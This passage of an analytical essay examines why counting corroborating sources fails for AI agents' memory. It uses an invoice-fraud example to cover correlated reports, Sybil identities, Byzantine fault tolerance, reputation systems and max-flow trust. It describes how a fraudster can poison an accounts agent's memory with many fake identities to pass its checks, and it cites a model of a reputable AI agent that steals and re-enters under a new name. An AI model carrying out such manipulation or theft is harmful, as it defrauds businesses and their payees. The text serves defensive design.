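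It would also be wrong to treat all reports from one document as a single report, because a second reader may notice something that the first missed. Bara measures how much this helps in a model where the sources estimate a quantity. The document differs from the truth by an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and each reader adds a separate reading error with variance $\nu^2$. Averaging $m$ reports shrinks the reading errors but leaves the document's error in place. The precision of the combined estimate is

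$$J_m = \frac{1}{\sigma^2 + \nu^2/m}$$

which can never exceed $1/\sigma^2$. The $m$ reports are worth

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + \rho(m-1)}$$

independent ones, where $\rho = \sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\nu^2)$ is the share of each report's error variance that comes from the document. Survey statisticians use the same correction when they interview several people from one neighbourhood. If a third of the variance comes from the document, two reports are worth 1.5 independent ones, 32 are worth about 2.8, and no number of reports is worth more than 3.

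The formula is exact only when the errors are normally distributed and every pair of reports is equally correlated, but its extreme case still fits the supplier's email well. An agent copies an account number from an email with almost no error, so nearly all the risk comes from the email itself and $\rho$ is close to 1. However many times the agent or its colleagues read the email, their readings count as about one report.

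### Thirty-two readings of one memo

Bara tested the model with more than 20,000 calls to a small language model in the class of Anthropic's Haiku. The language model read memos about the quarterly revenue of fictional companies. Each memo gave one division's revenue outright, another's as a percentage of the first and a third's as growth over the previous quarter, and the language model had to work out the total. Each memo's total differed from the company's true revenue by a random amount. Bara then combined the language model's answers into an estimate of the true revenue with a 95% interval, and measured how often the interval contained the true figure. He calls this share the coverage, and it should be about 0.95 for a well-calibrated 95% interval.

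With one report on each of 300 companies, the interval's coverage was 0.940. Bara then added more reports on the same memo and combined them as if they were independent. With 32 reports, coverage fell to 0.263, because counting them as 32 separate pieces of evidence made the interval very narrow while the estimate hardly improved. A method that allowed for the shared memo kept coverage between 0.850 and 0.940.

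Coverage was low because the reports shared a memo, not because there were many of them. Bara kept the number of reports at 16 and increased the number of memos behind them, each with its own error. With one memo behind all 16 reports, the method that assumed independence had a coverage of 0.400. With 16 memos, one for each report, its coverage rose to 0.927, the same as for the method that tracked the memos.

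The tracking method was still somewhat overconfident when many reports shared a memo, because it assumed that the model's errors were independent from one reading to the next. If so, averaging 32 readings would have cut the error variance from about 7,600 to 2,700, but the measured variance fell only from about 9,200 to 7,500. The model tended to misread the same memo in the same way each time, and Bara estimated the correlation between its reading errors at 0.719. Using his estimates, the formula for effective reports gives 32 readings the weight of about 1.2 independent ones.

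Bara labels this correction exploratory because he tried it only after the simpler model had failed. But he estimated the correlation from a separate set of 100 companies, and the estimate correctly predicted the variance for all six report counts. A method that included the correlation restored coverage to between 0.940 and 0.953.

The experiments used one small model on one kind of synthetic memo, and many of the reading errors were arithmetic mistakes. A stronger model would make fewer reading errors, but counting its reports would be no better a measure of evidence. As reading errors shrink, the document's own error makes up more of the total, and $\rho$ moves towards 1. The correlation of 0.719 comes from repeated readings by the same model, so it is weak evidence about models from different companies.

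These results support counting evidence roots instead of reports. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) proposes such a rule for agent memory. The rule traces each claim to its original sources and treats two claims as independent only if each has at least one acceptable root and they share none. The fraudster's five messages would pass this test. As Bara points out, separate roots in the record don't guarantee independence. Two documents may draw on a third that nobody recorded, and people who gain from appearing independent can hide what they copied.

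*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) tests several policies, including one that was given perfect information about which sources had copied which. This policy never stored a claim whose only support was a copy, whether word for word or reworded. When a separate source supported a claim, the policy stored it in 90% of configurations if it was true and in 95% if it was false. Perfect copy detection therefore keeps copies from counting as independent support, but it doesn't show whether the original claim is true or invented.

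### Witnesses who agree on an exact number

Philosophers have studied whether agreement can make up for doubts about the witnesses. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, imagines three dubious witnesses to a robbery. One says that John was at the scene, another that he has a gun, and a third that he paid a large sum into his bank account shortly afterwards. Each report is weak evidence alone, but together they are fairly convincing. Olsson also notes that a well-made novel is coherent but usually untrue. He credits C. I. Lewis with the view that coherence can amplify credibility but not create it, so the reports need some credibility to begin with.

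Probability theory supports Lewis here. In his later book *Against Coherence*, Olsson showed that agreement between independent witnesses counts as evidence only if each witness has some credibility alone, meaning that a single report would make the claim more likely. Poston (2021), in *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence*, lists similar proofs by Michael Huemer and by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann. The formula for two reports agrees, since at $p = 1/2$ it gives 1/2, and adding more such reports doesn't change the result. An email from an address that anyone could have registered may be close to $p = 1/2$, because a fraudster is at least as likely to send it as the supplier.

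When witnesses have some credibility, their agreement on a specific detail is especially persuasive. In Olsson's examples, two witnesses who both name Steve are more striking than two who both say it was Steve, Martin or David. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026), discussing legal proof, explains that two people who are lying independently are unlikely to invent the same unusual story. Bovens and Hartmann's chapter *Testimony* (2003) calls this "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning and describes cases in which an implausible report from several independent witnesses inspires more confidence than a plausible one.

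An eight-digit account number has 100 million possible values, so two sources who guessed separately would almost never give the same wrong one. Honest sources can still share a mistake if both have the supplier's old number on file, but that can't explain agreement on a new number. That agreement must have a common cause. Either both sources learned the supplier's real account number, or both got a false one from the same place. A fraudster who writes two emails can paste the same false number into both, easily producing an exact match that would be convincing if it came from independent witnesses.

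Agreement can also change how much the witnesses themselves seem worth believing. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, ask whether it is better to get the same result from two instruments or twice from one. A reliable instrument in their model always reports the truth. An unreliable one gives a positive result with some fixed probability $b$, whatever the truth is. If $r$ is the chance that an instrument is reliable, two instruments provide stronger support only when

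$$2(1-b)(1-r) < 1$$

With $r = 0.3$ and $b = 0.2$, the left side is 1.12, so two positive results from the same instrument are better evidence. An unreliable instrument would seldom give two positives in a row, so the repetition suggests that this one works. If unreliable sources give random results, then independent sources are not always better evidence than one consistent source.

People seem to reason in much the same way. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, gave participants reports of an unlikely claim. The first report lowered their trust in its source, and further reports that agreed raised it again. Trust fell again when participants learned that the sources shared a background, such as the same poor school. A clerk who is suspicious of the first notice of new bank details may therefore trust it more after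 the fraudster's second message. Participants in the experiment were told how the sources were connected, but the fraudster won't tell the clerk that both messages came from the same person.

### When one party may control every source

A corroboration gate filters out most independent random errors because they rarely agree. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) studies errors that do agree, using police identity parades as an example. Each witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. But in 1% of cases, the police have run the parade so badly that each witness has a 90% chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence start out equally likely, confidence in guilt peaks below 95% with three unanimous witnesses, then falls as more witnesses agree because a badly run parade becomes the better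 explanation. Even if only one parade in 10,000 is biased, ten matching identifications are weaker evidence than three.

Gunn and colleagues connect this to a rule of ancient Jewish law under which a court acquitted a defendant if all its judges voted to condemn him. They don't suggest that the ancient court knew the mathematics, and judges who talk to each other aren't independent. For modern systems, they advise caution with rules that trigger an action once agreement passes a threshold, if a single hidden failure could produce all of it.

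A fraudster is worse than a badly run parade, because he produces agreement only when the claim is false. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. The accounts agent consults $k$ sources about an account number $v$, and all of them say that it is genuine. With probability $a$, one party controls all $k$ sources and makes them support $v$ only if it is false. Otherwise the sources are independent and each is right with probability $p$. Unanimous support then has probability $(1-a)p^k$ if $v$ is genuine. If $v$ is false, the sources may all be honestly mistaken or all be under the attacker's control, so the probability is $(1-a)(1-p)^k + a$. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio, the factor by which unanimous support should multiply the odds that $v$ is genuine:

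$$\text{LR}_k = \frac{(1-a)\,p^k}{(1-a)(1-p)^k + a}$$

With $p = 0.9$, the ratios are as follows.

| Chance of a single controller | $k = 1$ | $k = 2$ | $k = 3$ | $k = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a = 0$ | 9 | 81 | 729 | 6,561 |
| $a = 0.001$ | 9 | 74 | 364 | 596 |
| $a = 0.01$ | 8 | 40 | 66 | 64 |
| $a = 0.1$ | 4.3 | 6.7 | 6.5 | 5.9 |

At $a = 0.01$, the second source is very useful, the third helps a little and the fourth does slight harm. Honest sources with 90% accuracy should sometimes disagree, so a long run of agreement begins to suggest an attacker. By $k = 44$ the likelihood ratio is below 1, and unanimous support is evidence against the account number. In the identity parade, by contrast, confidence only falls back towards its starting point, because a biased parade picks out the suspect whether or not he is guilty.

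Whatever the values of $k$ and $p$, the ratio can't exceed $(1-a)/a$, which is 99 when $a = 0.01$. Better sources can bring the ratio closer to 99, but only a lower chance of common control can raise it above 99. Whether a given ratio is enough depends on the starting odds. If only one in ten notices of new bank details were genuine, the ratio of 66 reached with three sources would leave a 12% chance of paying a fraudster.

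The table treats each source as answering yes or no about $v$. If each source gives an account number instead, honest mistakes almost never match. Assume that every number is equally likely beforehand and that mistakes are spread evenly, again with $a = 0.01$ and $p = 0.9$. The odds that the agreed number is right are then about 8 to 1 with one source and 80 to 1 with two, but they fall to 72 to 1 with three and 65 to 1 with four. The second source removes nearly all the risk of an honest mistake, and further sources do not reduce the risk of fraud.

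The example favors the gate in one respect, because it fixes the $k$ sources in advance. Many gates open as soon as any $k$ sources support a value, regardless of how many others stay silent. A fraudster can then supply his own sources, and $a$ becomes the chance that someone has tried to do this.

A higher threshold helps against an attacker only to the extent that each new source is another obstacle. In the last row of the table, there is a 10% chance that one party controls every source, and adding sources barely helps. If an attacker instead has to take over each source separately, with a 10% chance of success each time, the ratio for one source is still 4.3, but every additional source multiplies it by 4.3, giving 18 for two, 77 for three and 330 for four.

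## Why counting identities fails without a trusted certifier

An additional source makes an attack harder only if the agent can tell when two names belong to one person. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) examines whether a computer can do this for parties it knows only through a network. The paper considers peer-to-peer systems, in which strangers' computers store one another's files or share calculations. Such a system might keep a file on five machines so that one bad machine can't destroy it. If the five are actually one machine using five names, the extra copies don't protect the file.

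### Entities, identities and messages

In Douceur's model, an *entity* is the actual actor behind an identity, such as a person or a company's computer. Entities communicate only by sending messages, which are strings of bits. A correct entity follows the rules and presents one identity that persists across messages. A faulty entity can do anything its resources allow, including presenting several identities. A correct "local entity" must decide which identities to accept, ideally all the legitimate ones and none of the counterfeits.

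The accounts agent is the local entity here. The supplier and the fraudster are entities, and their email addresses are identities.

Douceur's model favors the defender by assuming that every message reaches everyone within a bounded time, that nobody can block anyone else's messages, and that the cryptography works. But cryptography can only show that the same key signed two messages, not that two keys have different owners. The model excludes direct cables between machines, because a cable would itself identify a distinct machine at the other end.

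The local entity can learn about other entities from a trusted agency, from its own tests or from what other entities tell it. Douceur's four lemmas cover the case with no trusted agency.

### Testing identities directly

Two strangers can prove they are two only by doing something one couldn't do alone. Douceur considers tests of communication, storage and computing power. The local entity could accept only replies that arrive within a short window, ask each identity to store a large amount of unique data, or set each one a puzzle. For the puzzle, the local entity sends a random number $y$, and the identity must find $x$ and $z$ such that a hash of the three joined numbers ends in $n$ zeros. Each extra zero doubles the work of finding an answer, but checking an answer still takes a single calculation.

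Such a test must be easy enough for the weakest honest participant to pass. A faulty entity with $\rho$ times the resources of that participant can therefore present $\lfloor\rho\rfloor$ identities ($\rho$ rounded down), by Lemma 1. Suppose the accounts agent sets a puzzle that a small supplier's old office computer can just solve in time. A fraudster who rents a server 50 times as fast can pass as 50 suppliers. He needs a machine only twice as fast as the supplier's to open a gate at $k = 2$.

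The local entity must also test all identities at the same time (Lemma 2). Otherwise a faulty entity can pass the test under one name, free its resources and pass again under another, any number of times. This is a particular problem for agent memory, where sources accumulate over weeks. If the agent tests one correspondent in March and another in April, the same computer can pass both times. To rely on the number of sources behind a claim, the agent would have to contact them all again and test them together.

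Storage is a partial exception, because the local entity can keep asking each identity for new excerpts of the data it stores and drop any identity that fails to provide them. But the test works only if the data fills most of each participant's storage, and few suppliers would give up that much storage to confirm a bank account.

### Letting accepted identities vouch for others

A system could save effort by accepting any new identity that $q$ accepted identities vouch for. This rule has the same structure as a corroboration gate, with an account number in place of the new identity and the threshold $k$ in place of $q$.

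Lemma 3 shows that the rule fails if a set $F$ of faulty entities has at least $q$ members, or if its combined resources equal those of $q + |F|$ minimally capable entities. Such a set can get any number of counterfeit identities accepted. The proof uses Lemma 1 to show that the faulty entities can use their resources to pass the direct test $q$ times, with the extra $|F|$ allowing for rounding down. Their $q$ accepted identities can then vouch for all the other counterfeit identities without using more resources.

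The fraudster therefore has to meet the threshold only once. After the agent counts two of his names as sources, he can use them to support a false account number for this supplier and then for others. If the agent also lets existing sources introduce new ones, he can use his two names to introduce a third and a fourth, and soon meet a higher threshold too.

Agents that vouch honestly can be fooled as well. Suppose 12 agents in a company share a memory, each tests its correspondents on its own schedule, and the memory accepts any correspondent that three agents vouch for. A fraudster with the resources to pass only one test at a time can divide the agents into four groups of three and show each group a different name at a different time. Three honest agents then vouch for each of the four names. By Lemma 4, if the correct entities in a set $C$ don't coordinate their tests and $q$ of them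 must vouch for an identity, even the weakest faulty entity can establish $\lfloor |C|/q \rfloor$ identities. Requiring six agents to vouch for each name would still leave the fraudster with two names, enough for $k = 2$.

Douceur ends with three conditions for doing without an authority: all entities have nearly the same resources, everyone tests all identities at the same time, and the number of vouchers exceeds the number of faulty entities in the whole system. He considers them unrealistic for a large system. For an agent with a public inbox, the third condition would require $k$ to be larger than the number of fraudsters who might write to it.

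### Where the comparison is loose

In Douceur's paper, identities vouch that other identities are distinct, whereas sources in an agent's memory vouch for a claim. Even with a perfect defence against Sybil identities, an agent that counts identities would treat the four colleagues who forwarded a forged email as four sources.

In another respect, the agent is better off than Douceur's local entity. A claim about a bank account can be checked outside the network, by the bank that holds the account. Douceur's argument is also about entities that are unknown at first, whereas the company has already dealt with the supplier, and a clerk can phone it on a number from an old contract.

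The lemmas therefore prove failure only for corroboration gates that accept strangers as sources and then rely on how many there are.

### Why Byzantine fault tolerance doesn't rescue the gate

Computer scientists have studied for more than 40 years how a group of machines can produce the right answer when some of them send false information. A machine with a *Byzantine* fault may do anything, including coordinating with other faulty machines. Well-designed systems can tolerate such faults, which might suggest that a corroboration gate could too.

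*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) describes a service that runs identical copies, called replicas, on $n$ machines, at most $f$ of which are faulty. A client sends a request and waits until $f + 1$ different replicas return the same result. At least one of them must be honest, so the result is correct. The client's rule is a corroboration gate with $k = f + 1$.

The service needs at least $3f + 1$ replicas to tolerate $f$ faulty ones. It can't wait for replies from more than $n - f$ of the $n$ replicas, because the faulty ones may never answer. But the $f$ silent replicas may be honest and slow, in which case $f$ of the replies come from faulty replicas. The $n - 2f$ honest replies must outnumber those, so $n - 2f > f$, or $n > 3f$.

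This guarantee depends on a limit on $f$. Castro and Liskov can assume one because the set of replicas is fixed and everyone knows their keys. They also assume that replicas fail independently, and recommend giving each one different software, a different password and a different administrator. A public inbox neither restricts who can send to it nor ensures that the senders are independent.

Suppose three honest sources give the supplier's old account number, and a fraudster has one identity. With $n = 4$, the rule tolerates one faulty source and requires two matching reports, so the fraudster fails. Now suppose that anyone can register as a source and that the agent recalculates $f$ and the threshold after each registration.

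| Fraudster's identities | Total, $n$ | Faulty sources tolerated, $f$ | Matching reports required, $f + 1$ | False number passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | No |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| 4 | 7 | 2 | 3 | Yes |
| 7 | 10 | 3 | 4 | Yes |

The fraudster needs only one extra identity. With two, both the old and the new account numbers have enough support, so a gate that checks only for support will accept either. The threshold rises as he adds identities, but more slowly than the number of identities he has. Against $h$ honest sources, he always succeeds once he has at least $h/2$ identities.

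A cleverer protocol wouldn't solve the problem. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2023), in *Permissionless Consensus*, prove this for the standard problem of Byzantine agreement, in which all honest participants must reach the same decision and, if everyone starts with the same value, must choose that value. When identities are free and unlimited, no protocol can guarantee this, however small the share of faulty participants. The proof compares three situations, which can be put in terms of the two account numbers:

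1. Everyone starts with the old number. One faulty participant invents a crowd who behave exactly like honest participants with the new number. The real honest participants must decide on the old one.
2. One honest participant, Ann, starts with the old number and the other honest participants start with the new one. The faulty participant invents a crowd that makes Ann's messages identical to those in the first situation. She therefore decides on the old number, and the other honest participants must agree with her.
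3. Everyone starts with the new number, so the honest participants must choose it. But Ann is now faulty and behaves as she did before. The others see exactly what they saw in the second situation, where they chose the old number.

No such protocol exists, because the same messages would have to lead to two different decisions. Only two participants are ever faulty, and two can be an arbitrarily small share of a large enough group. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden conclude that any useful limit on attackers must involve something "scarce and costly to acquire".

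An unknown number of participants is a smaller problem than cheap identities. *Byzantine Agreement with Unknown Participants and Failures* (Khanchandani and Wattenhofer, 2021) shows that participants can agree even if nobody knows their number $n$ or the number of faulty ones $f$, provided that each has one unique identifier, messages arrive on a known schedule and $n > 3f$. The accounts agent could therefore handle an unknown number of sources if each party had only one name.

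Some systems avoid the limit on faulty participants. *Byzantine Eventual Consistency and the Fundamental Limits of Peer-to-Peer Databases* (2020) describes databases that keep working correctly however many participants are faulty, which makes them immune to Sybil attacks. They suit applications in which updates can be merged without breaking the application's rules. An agent's memory could store every notice of new bank details this way, labelled with its sender, but the agent would still have to choose one account when paying an invoice.

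Even with a fixed set of replicas, fault tolerance keeps the service working correctly but doesn't ensure that the data people put into it is true. Castro and Liskov note that a faulty client can write garbage to a shared file, and they rely on access control to limit the damage. If someone with permission to edit the supplier register entered the fraudster's account number, every non-faulty replica would store it.

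### What cheap names cost honest newcomers

An agent might instead give more weight to sources with a good record. But if names are free, a source with a bad record can drop its name and return as a newcomer, which researchers call *whitewashing*. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyzes how this affects honest newcomers.

In their model, a large population of players meets in random pairs each round. If both players cooperate, each earns 1. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 2 and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. Everyone can see the full history of each name. In every round, a fraction $\alpha$ of the players leaves and new players replace them. Players can also take a new name for free, and nobody can tell those who do from real newcomers.

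When names are permanent, players can cooperate with everyone except those who have just broken the rules. This no longer works if names are free, because a player can cheat, change names and be trusted as a newcomer. The players could instead threaten to stop cooperating altogether after a single violation, but in a large population someone will soon make a mistake or cause trouble on purpose, which would end cooperation for everyone.

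What does work is making newcomers "pay their dues". When a newcomer meets an established player in good standing, the newcomer cooperates and the established player sometimes cheats. Cheating an equal gains a player 1. To make this unprofitable, the expected cost of starting again must be at least 1, and a player has only a $1 - \alpha$ chance of still being around to pay it. For a large population with very few mistakes, established players must cheat newcomers with probability

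$$\hat q = \frac{1}{(1-\alpha)(2-\alpha)}$$

If a tenth of the players leave each round, this is about 58%. A newcomer's average payoff in the first round is then slightly below 0, instead of 1. Established players receive about half of this shortfall, and no one receives the other half. Overall, players earn $1 - \alpha/(2-\alpha)$ of what full cooperation would give them, or about 95% here.

Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does substantially better than distrusting newcomers when the population is large and mistakes are rare but unavoidable. Newcomers are distrusted because anyone can freely take a new name, and a friendlier policy would invite abuse.

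They also report that traders of cards for the game Magic expected the person without a reputation to send their card first. In an online support group for about 400 parents of premature babies, a person who said she was a 15-year-old girl deceived the members for months. Afterwards the members agreed to let a coordinator verify that they were parents, and the atmosphere of suspicion discouraged some newcomers.

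The same thing can happen to a new but honest source. Suppose the supplier really has changed banks, and an outside bookkeeping firm it has just hired writes to the accounts agent for the first time to confirm the new account number. To the agent, the firm looks just like a name the fraudster registered that morning. If the agent counts new sources in full, the fraudster can create as many as he needs. If it ignores them until they have a record, the firm's correct report doesn't count when the supplier needs it, so the payment is delayed and the clerk has to make a phone call.

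Newer systems for AI agents treat newcomers similarly. In the marketplace design in *Anduin* (2026), a newly listed provider has no rating until at least one "co-user" has adopted it. A co-user is a buyer connected to the buyer who is choosing a provider.

Dues may not be enough to stop invoice fraud. In Friedman and Resnick's model, cheating always gains the same small amount, but a diverted payment could be worth more than years of honest business under one name. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an AI agent whose reputation attracts business. It can earn a fee $f$ on each unit of that business, or steal a share $\theta$ of it and start again with a poor reputation. If reputation changes very slowly and the agent has posted no deposit, a better reputation makes stealing *more* tempting when

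$$\theta(1-\beta) > f$$

where $\beta$ is the value the agent places on next period's income relative to this period's. With their baseline figures of $\theta = 0.7$ and $f = 0.06$, this happens when $\beta$ is below about 0.91. A long record is therefore not always reassuring, since a source with an excellent reputation may be able to redirect the largest payments.

### Entry fees and names that can't be replaced

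Friedman and Resnick considered charging for each name. A fee deters players from changing names, and newcomers who have paid it no longer need to be treated badly. But a fee large enough to deter rich players may exclude poor ones. In one of their examples, money matters a hundred times less to rich players than to poor ones, and players stay for ten rounds on average. Deterring a rich player from cheating would take a fee of about 111 units, but a poor player could expect to earn only 10 units from taking part. The accounts agent would have the same problem if it charged sources a fee. A fraudster expecting a large payment might pay the fee readily, while an honest bookkeeper would have little reason to.

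Gatta and colleagues study a deposit that the market confiscates if the agent cheats. In their simulations, larger deposits generally reduced the range of situations in which cheating was profitable. But a deposit ties up money that honest agents could use elsewhere, so honest work becomes less profitable.

Friedman and Resnick preferred an identifier that its owner can't replace. A trusted intermediary gives each person at most one "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier for a particular setting, such as an auction site. A bad record then stays with its owner, so others can trust newcomers from the start. In their model, this restores almost full cooperation.

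The intermediary doesn't have to learn which identifier belongs to whom if it uses *blind signatures*, an electronic cryptographic method. Friedman and Resnick compare the method to sealing a letter in an envelope with carbon paper. A person writes the new identifier on the letter and signs the outside of the envelope. The intermediary checks that this person hasn't asked before and signs the envelope without opening it, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter.

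Such identifiers would help a corroboration gate because two of them would normally belong to two people. Someone would still need to verify each applicant's identity, and a fraudster could use another person's identity to obtain a second identifier. The method also doesn't show that the two people have separate evidence, or that either is honest.

### What remains possible

Given these results, the accounts agent still has a few ways to make an extra name less useful to a fraudster. One is to rely on an authority that certifies which identities belong to distinct parties. Louck describes TMA-NM as using the "logically central authority" that Douceur's result allows, since its monitor counts only principals that the operator has authenticated. This leaves open who should hold that authority and how separate the certified sources are.

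Some systems rely on a certifier implicitly. Douceur gives the example of CFS, a storage system that identified machines partly by their internet addresses and so depended on the organisation that allocates those addresses. He warned that a proposed privacy feature for internet addresses would undermine this way of identifying machines. An accounts agent that counts email domains would similarly depend on domain registrars, which prevent two customers from holding the same name but usually let one customer buy many names.

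Another option is to base influence on a scarce resource instead of the number of identities. Bitcoin does this with computing power, and many newer blockchains do it with locked-up cryptocurrency. A participant who divides the same resources among a thousand identities gains no influence. The accounts agent, however, would have to give more weight to sources that spend more, so how well this worked would depend on what an identity costs compared with the payment at stake.

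The agent can also start from parties the company already knows, and give a stranger weight only through a connection to those parties. *Anduin* suggests that new buyers in its marketplace begin with curated lists of approved providers, because they have no past purchases to judge by. Vouching is safer when it starts from known parties, but Douceur's third lemma still applies if a fraudster deceives or takes over enough of them. Systems that use trust graphs, which map who vouches for or deals with whom, try to limit how many Sybil identities the fraudster can then bring in.

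## Reputation systems and trust graphs

In a trust graph, each source is a point, and a link from one source to another records that the first has had good dealings with the second. An accounts agent using this graph could weigh sources by their standing instead of counting them. It would give weight to a bookkeeping firm that the company's bank and auditor both deal with, and ignore five email addresses that nobody knows. But the fraudster can create links as easily as names by having his identities vouch for one another, so the agent needs a way to score sources that gives this vouching no weight.

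### EigenTrust

Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003), in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, worked on this problem for file-sharing networks, where malicious peers (members' computers) answered requests with fake files. Each peer $i$ keeps a running total $s_{ij}$ for every peer $j$ it has used, equal to the number of satisfactory downloads minus the number of unsatisfactory ones. It then turns these totals into shares:

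$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max(s_{ij}, 0)}{\sum_k \max(s_{ik}, 0)}$$

Each peer's trust shares add up to 1, so a malicious peer can't give its friends a million points. But a share of zero may mean either a stranger or a cheat, and a peer with only one good contact gives that contact all of its trust.

EigenTrust combines everyone's shares into one score per peer by repeating this update until the scores settle:

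$$t^{(k+1)} = (1-a)\,C^{T} t^{(k)} + a\,p$$

Here $t$ is the list of scores, $C$ is the table of shares, $p$ spreads its weight over a few *pre-trusted* peers, such as the network's designers, and $a$ is a constant between 0 and 1. A peer's score is the share of time a visitor would spend there if, at each step, they jumped to a pre-trusted peer with probability $a$ and otherwise moved to a peer that the current peer trusts. The method closely resembles PageRank, Google's original way of ranking web pages.

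The jumps prevent Sybil identities from keeping trust by praising one another. Suppose three honest peers trust only one another, and 30 Sybil identities do the same. If every peer starts with an equal score and there are no jumps, the Sybil identities keep 91% of the trust forever. If the jumps go to one pre-trusted honest peer, the Sybil identities' share is multiplied by $1-a$ in every round and approaches zero, because no honest peer sends them any trust.

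### One misplaced recommendation

The protection weakens when an honest source mistakenly trusts a dishonest one. Suppose the accounts agent pre-trusts the company's bank, which trusts an auditor and a bookkeeping firm equally. The auditor trusts only the bank. The bookkeeping firm gives half its trust to the bank and half to the fraudster, who has done a few small jobs for the firm. With $a = 0.2$, the scores converge to the following values.

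| Fraudster's identities | Bank | Auditor | Bookkeeper | His first name | His second name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, which rates nobody | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.08 | – |
| Two, which praise only each other | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

Adding the second name doubles the first name's score and lifts it above that of the bookkeeper who recommended the fraudster. Together, the two names hold 31% of all trust. A visitor who reaches the fraudster can leave only by jumping, so the names' joint score is $(1-a)/a$ times the trust that the bookkeeper sends them, which is four times here. A third or a hundredth name wouldn't raise the total further. *Web3Recommend* (2023), a design for decentralised recommendations, gives this kind of reason for saying that EigenTrust's transitive trust is not Sybil-resistant.

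A larger $a$ helps because it gives other sources' opinions less weight. *Flow-based reputation* (2012) tested a related measure against an attacker who created many accounts to lower a target's reputation, and found that the attack did less harm when ratings carried less weight and when more users were pre-trusted. The fraudster could use the same attack to discredit the supplier's genuine contact, who might otherwise contradict him. But if the agent gives other sources' opinions very little weight, it relies mostly on the pre-trusted sources, and the graph adds little.

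### What the simulations tested

Kamvar and colleagues simulated a network with 63 good peers, three of them pre-trusted. When malicious peers made up 40% of the network and gave one another high ratings, about 87% of downloads were fake without a reputation system and about 10% with EigenTrust. Good peers sent faulty files by mistake 5% of the time, which accounted for roughly half of the remaining failures.

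In a separate simulation with 20 malicious peers and 53 good ones, the malicious peers did the most harm when they sent genuine files half the time, and 28% of all downloads were then fake. They were more efficient when they split the roles. Some acted as "spies", who kept their own records clean by sending only genuine files and gave all their trust to partners who sent only fakes. Together they could deliver 5,000 fake files while sending only about 400 genuine ones, compared with more than 1,000 when each peer mixed the two. In the accounts example, a spy would be a supplier who sends real invoices for real goods and vouches for the fraudster.

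Attackers could also exploit EigenTrust's provision for newcomers, which sends 10% of download requests to peers with no trust so that they can build a record. An attacker could fill this group with disposable identities and send one fake file from each, and honest newcomers would almost never be chosen. Kamvar and colleagues suggested making each identity harder to create, for example by requiring a captcha, but captchas are a weaker obstacle now than they were in 2003.

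The EigenTrust paper also describes a case it doesn't address, in which a peer sends a virus once in every 100 requests and the genuine file the rest of the time. Cutting fakes from 87% to 10% is a success for file sharing, but the accounts agent's main risk is the rare harmful item from a source that is usually reliable.

### Why the scores need a starting point

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, asked which scoring methods are safe from Sybil identities in principle. A reputation function takes a trust graph and gives each identity a score. Traupman describes the function as *symmetric* if relabelling the identities doesn't change their reputations, so that a score depends only on an identity's position in the graph. A function is Sybil-proof in rank if a party that ranks below someone can't use Sybil identities to bring any of its own identities level with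 or above that person.

Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric function is Sybil-proof, apart from trivial ones that give everyone the same score. In the proof, the fraudster copies the whole network, creating a false bank, a false auditor, a false bookkeeper and so on, with the same links among them as among the real ones. Because the two halves of the graph are now identical, a symmetric function must give the real bank and the false one equal scores. The fraudster then controls an identity that ranks as high as the real bank.

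In the original form of PageRank, the visitor jumps to a random page instead of a pre-trusted one, so most jumps land on an attacker's pages if he creates enough of them. He can then push one page's score towards half of the total for the whole web by linking all his other pages to it and linking it back to them.

Some writers also call a system symmetric if it shows every viewer the same scores. EigenTrust does that, but Cheng and Friedman's theorem doesn't apply to it because its pre-trusted peers have a special status that a copy wouldn't inherit. Still, a starting point alone doesn't make a function Sybil-proof, as the fraudster's second name showed.

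Some reputation functions measured from a chosen starting node are Sybil-proof. Any path from an honest starting node to a Sybil identity must include a link from an honest node to one the fraudster controls. A function is Sybil-proof if the links beyond that one can't increase the reputation that passes through it.

### Maximum flow

Maximum flow is one such function. Each link acts as a pipe whose capacity is the amount of trust it carries. A source's score is the most trust that can flow to it from the starting node, here the company.

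| Link | Capacity |
|---|---|
| Company to bank | 6 |
| Company to bookkeeper | 4 |
| Bank to supplier | 5 |
| Bookkeeper to supplier | 3 |
| Bookkeeper to fraudster | 2 |

The supplier's score is 8, with 5 coming through the bank and 3 through the bookkeeper. The fraudster's score is 2. Suppose he then creates 100 Sybil identities and connects them to his original identity and to one another with links of capacity 1,000. His original identity still scores 2, because all flow into his group must pass through the bookkeeper's link. This follows from the max-flow min-cut theorem, by which the maximum flow to a point equals the smallest total link capacity one would have to cut to isolate it.

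But each Sybil identity also scores 2, so a corroboration gate that counted sources with a score of at least 2 would count 101 sources. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) defines an attack as strongly beneficial if the Sybil identities' combined score can grow without limit relative to what the attacker earned honestly. Maximum flow stops any one identity from gaining, but it permits this attack.

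The gate can avoid the problem by calculating a single flow for the claim instead of one for each source. It adds a collecting point to the graph, connects to it every source that supports the new account number, and measures how much can flow there from the company. The fraudster and his 100 Sybil identities together deliver a flow of 2, the same as he would alone. If the gate requires 5, he can't pass by adding identities and needs more trust from honest sources.

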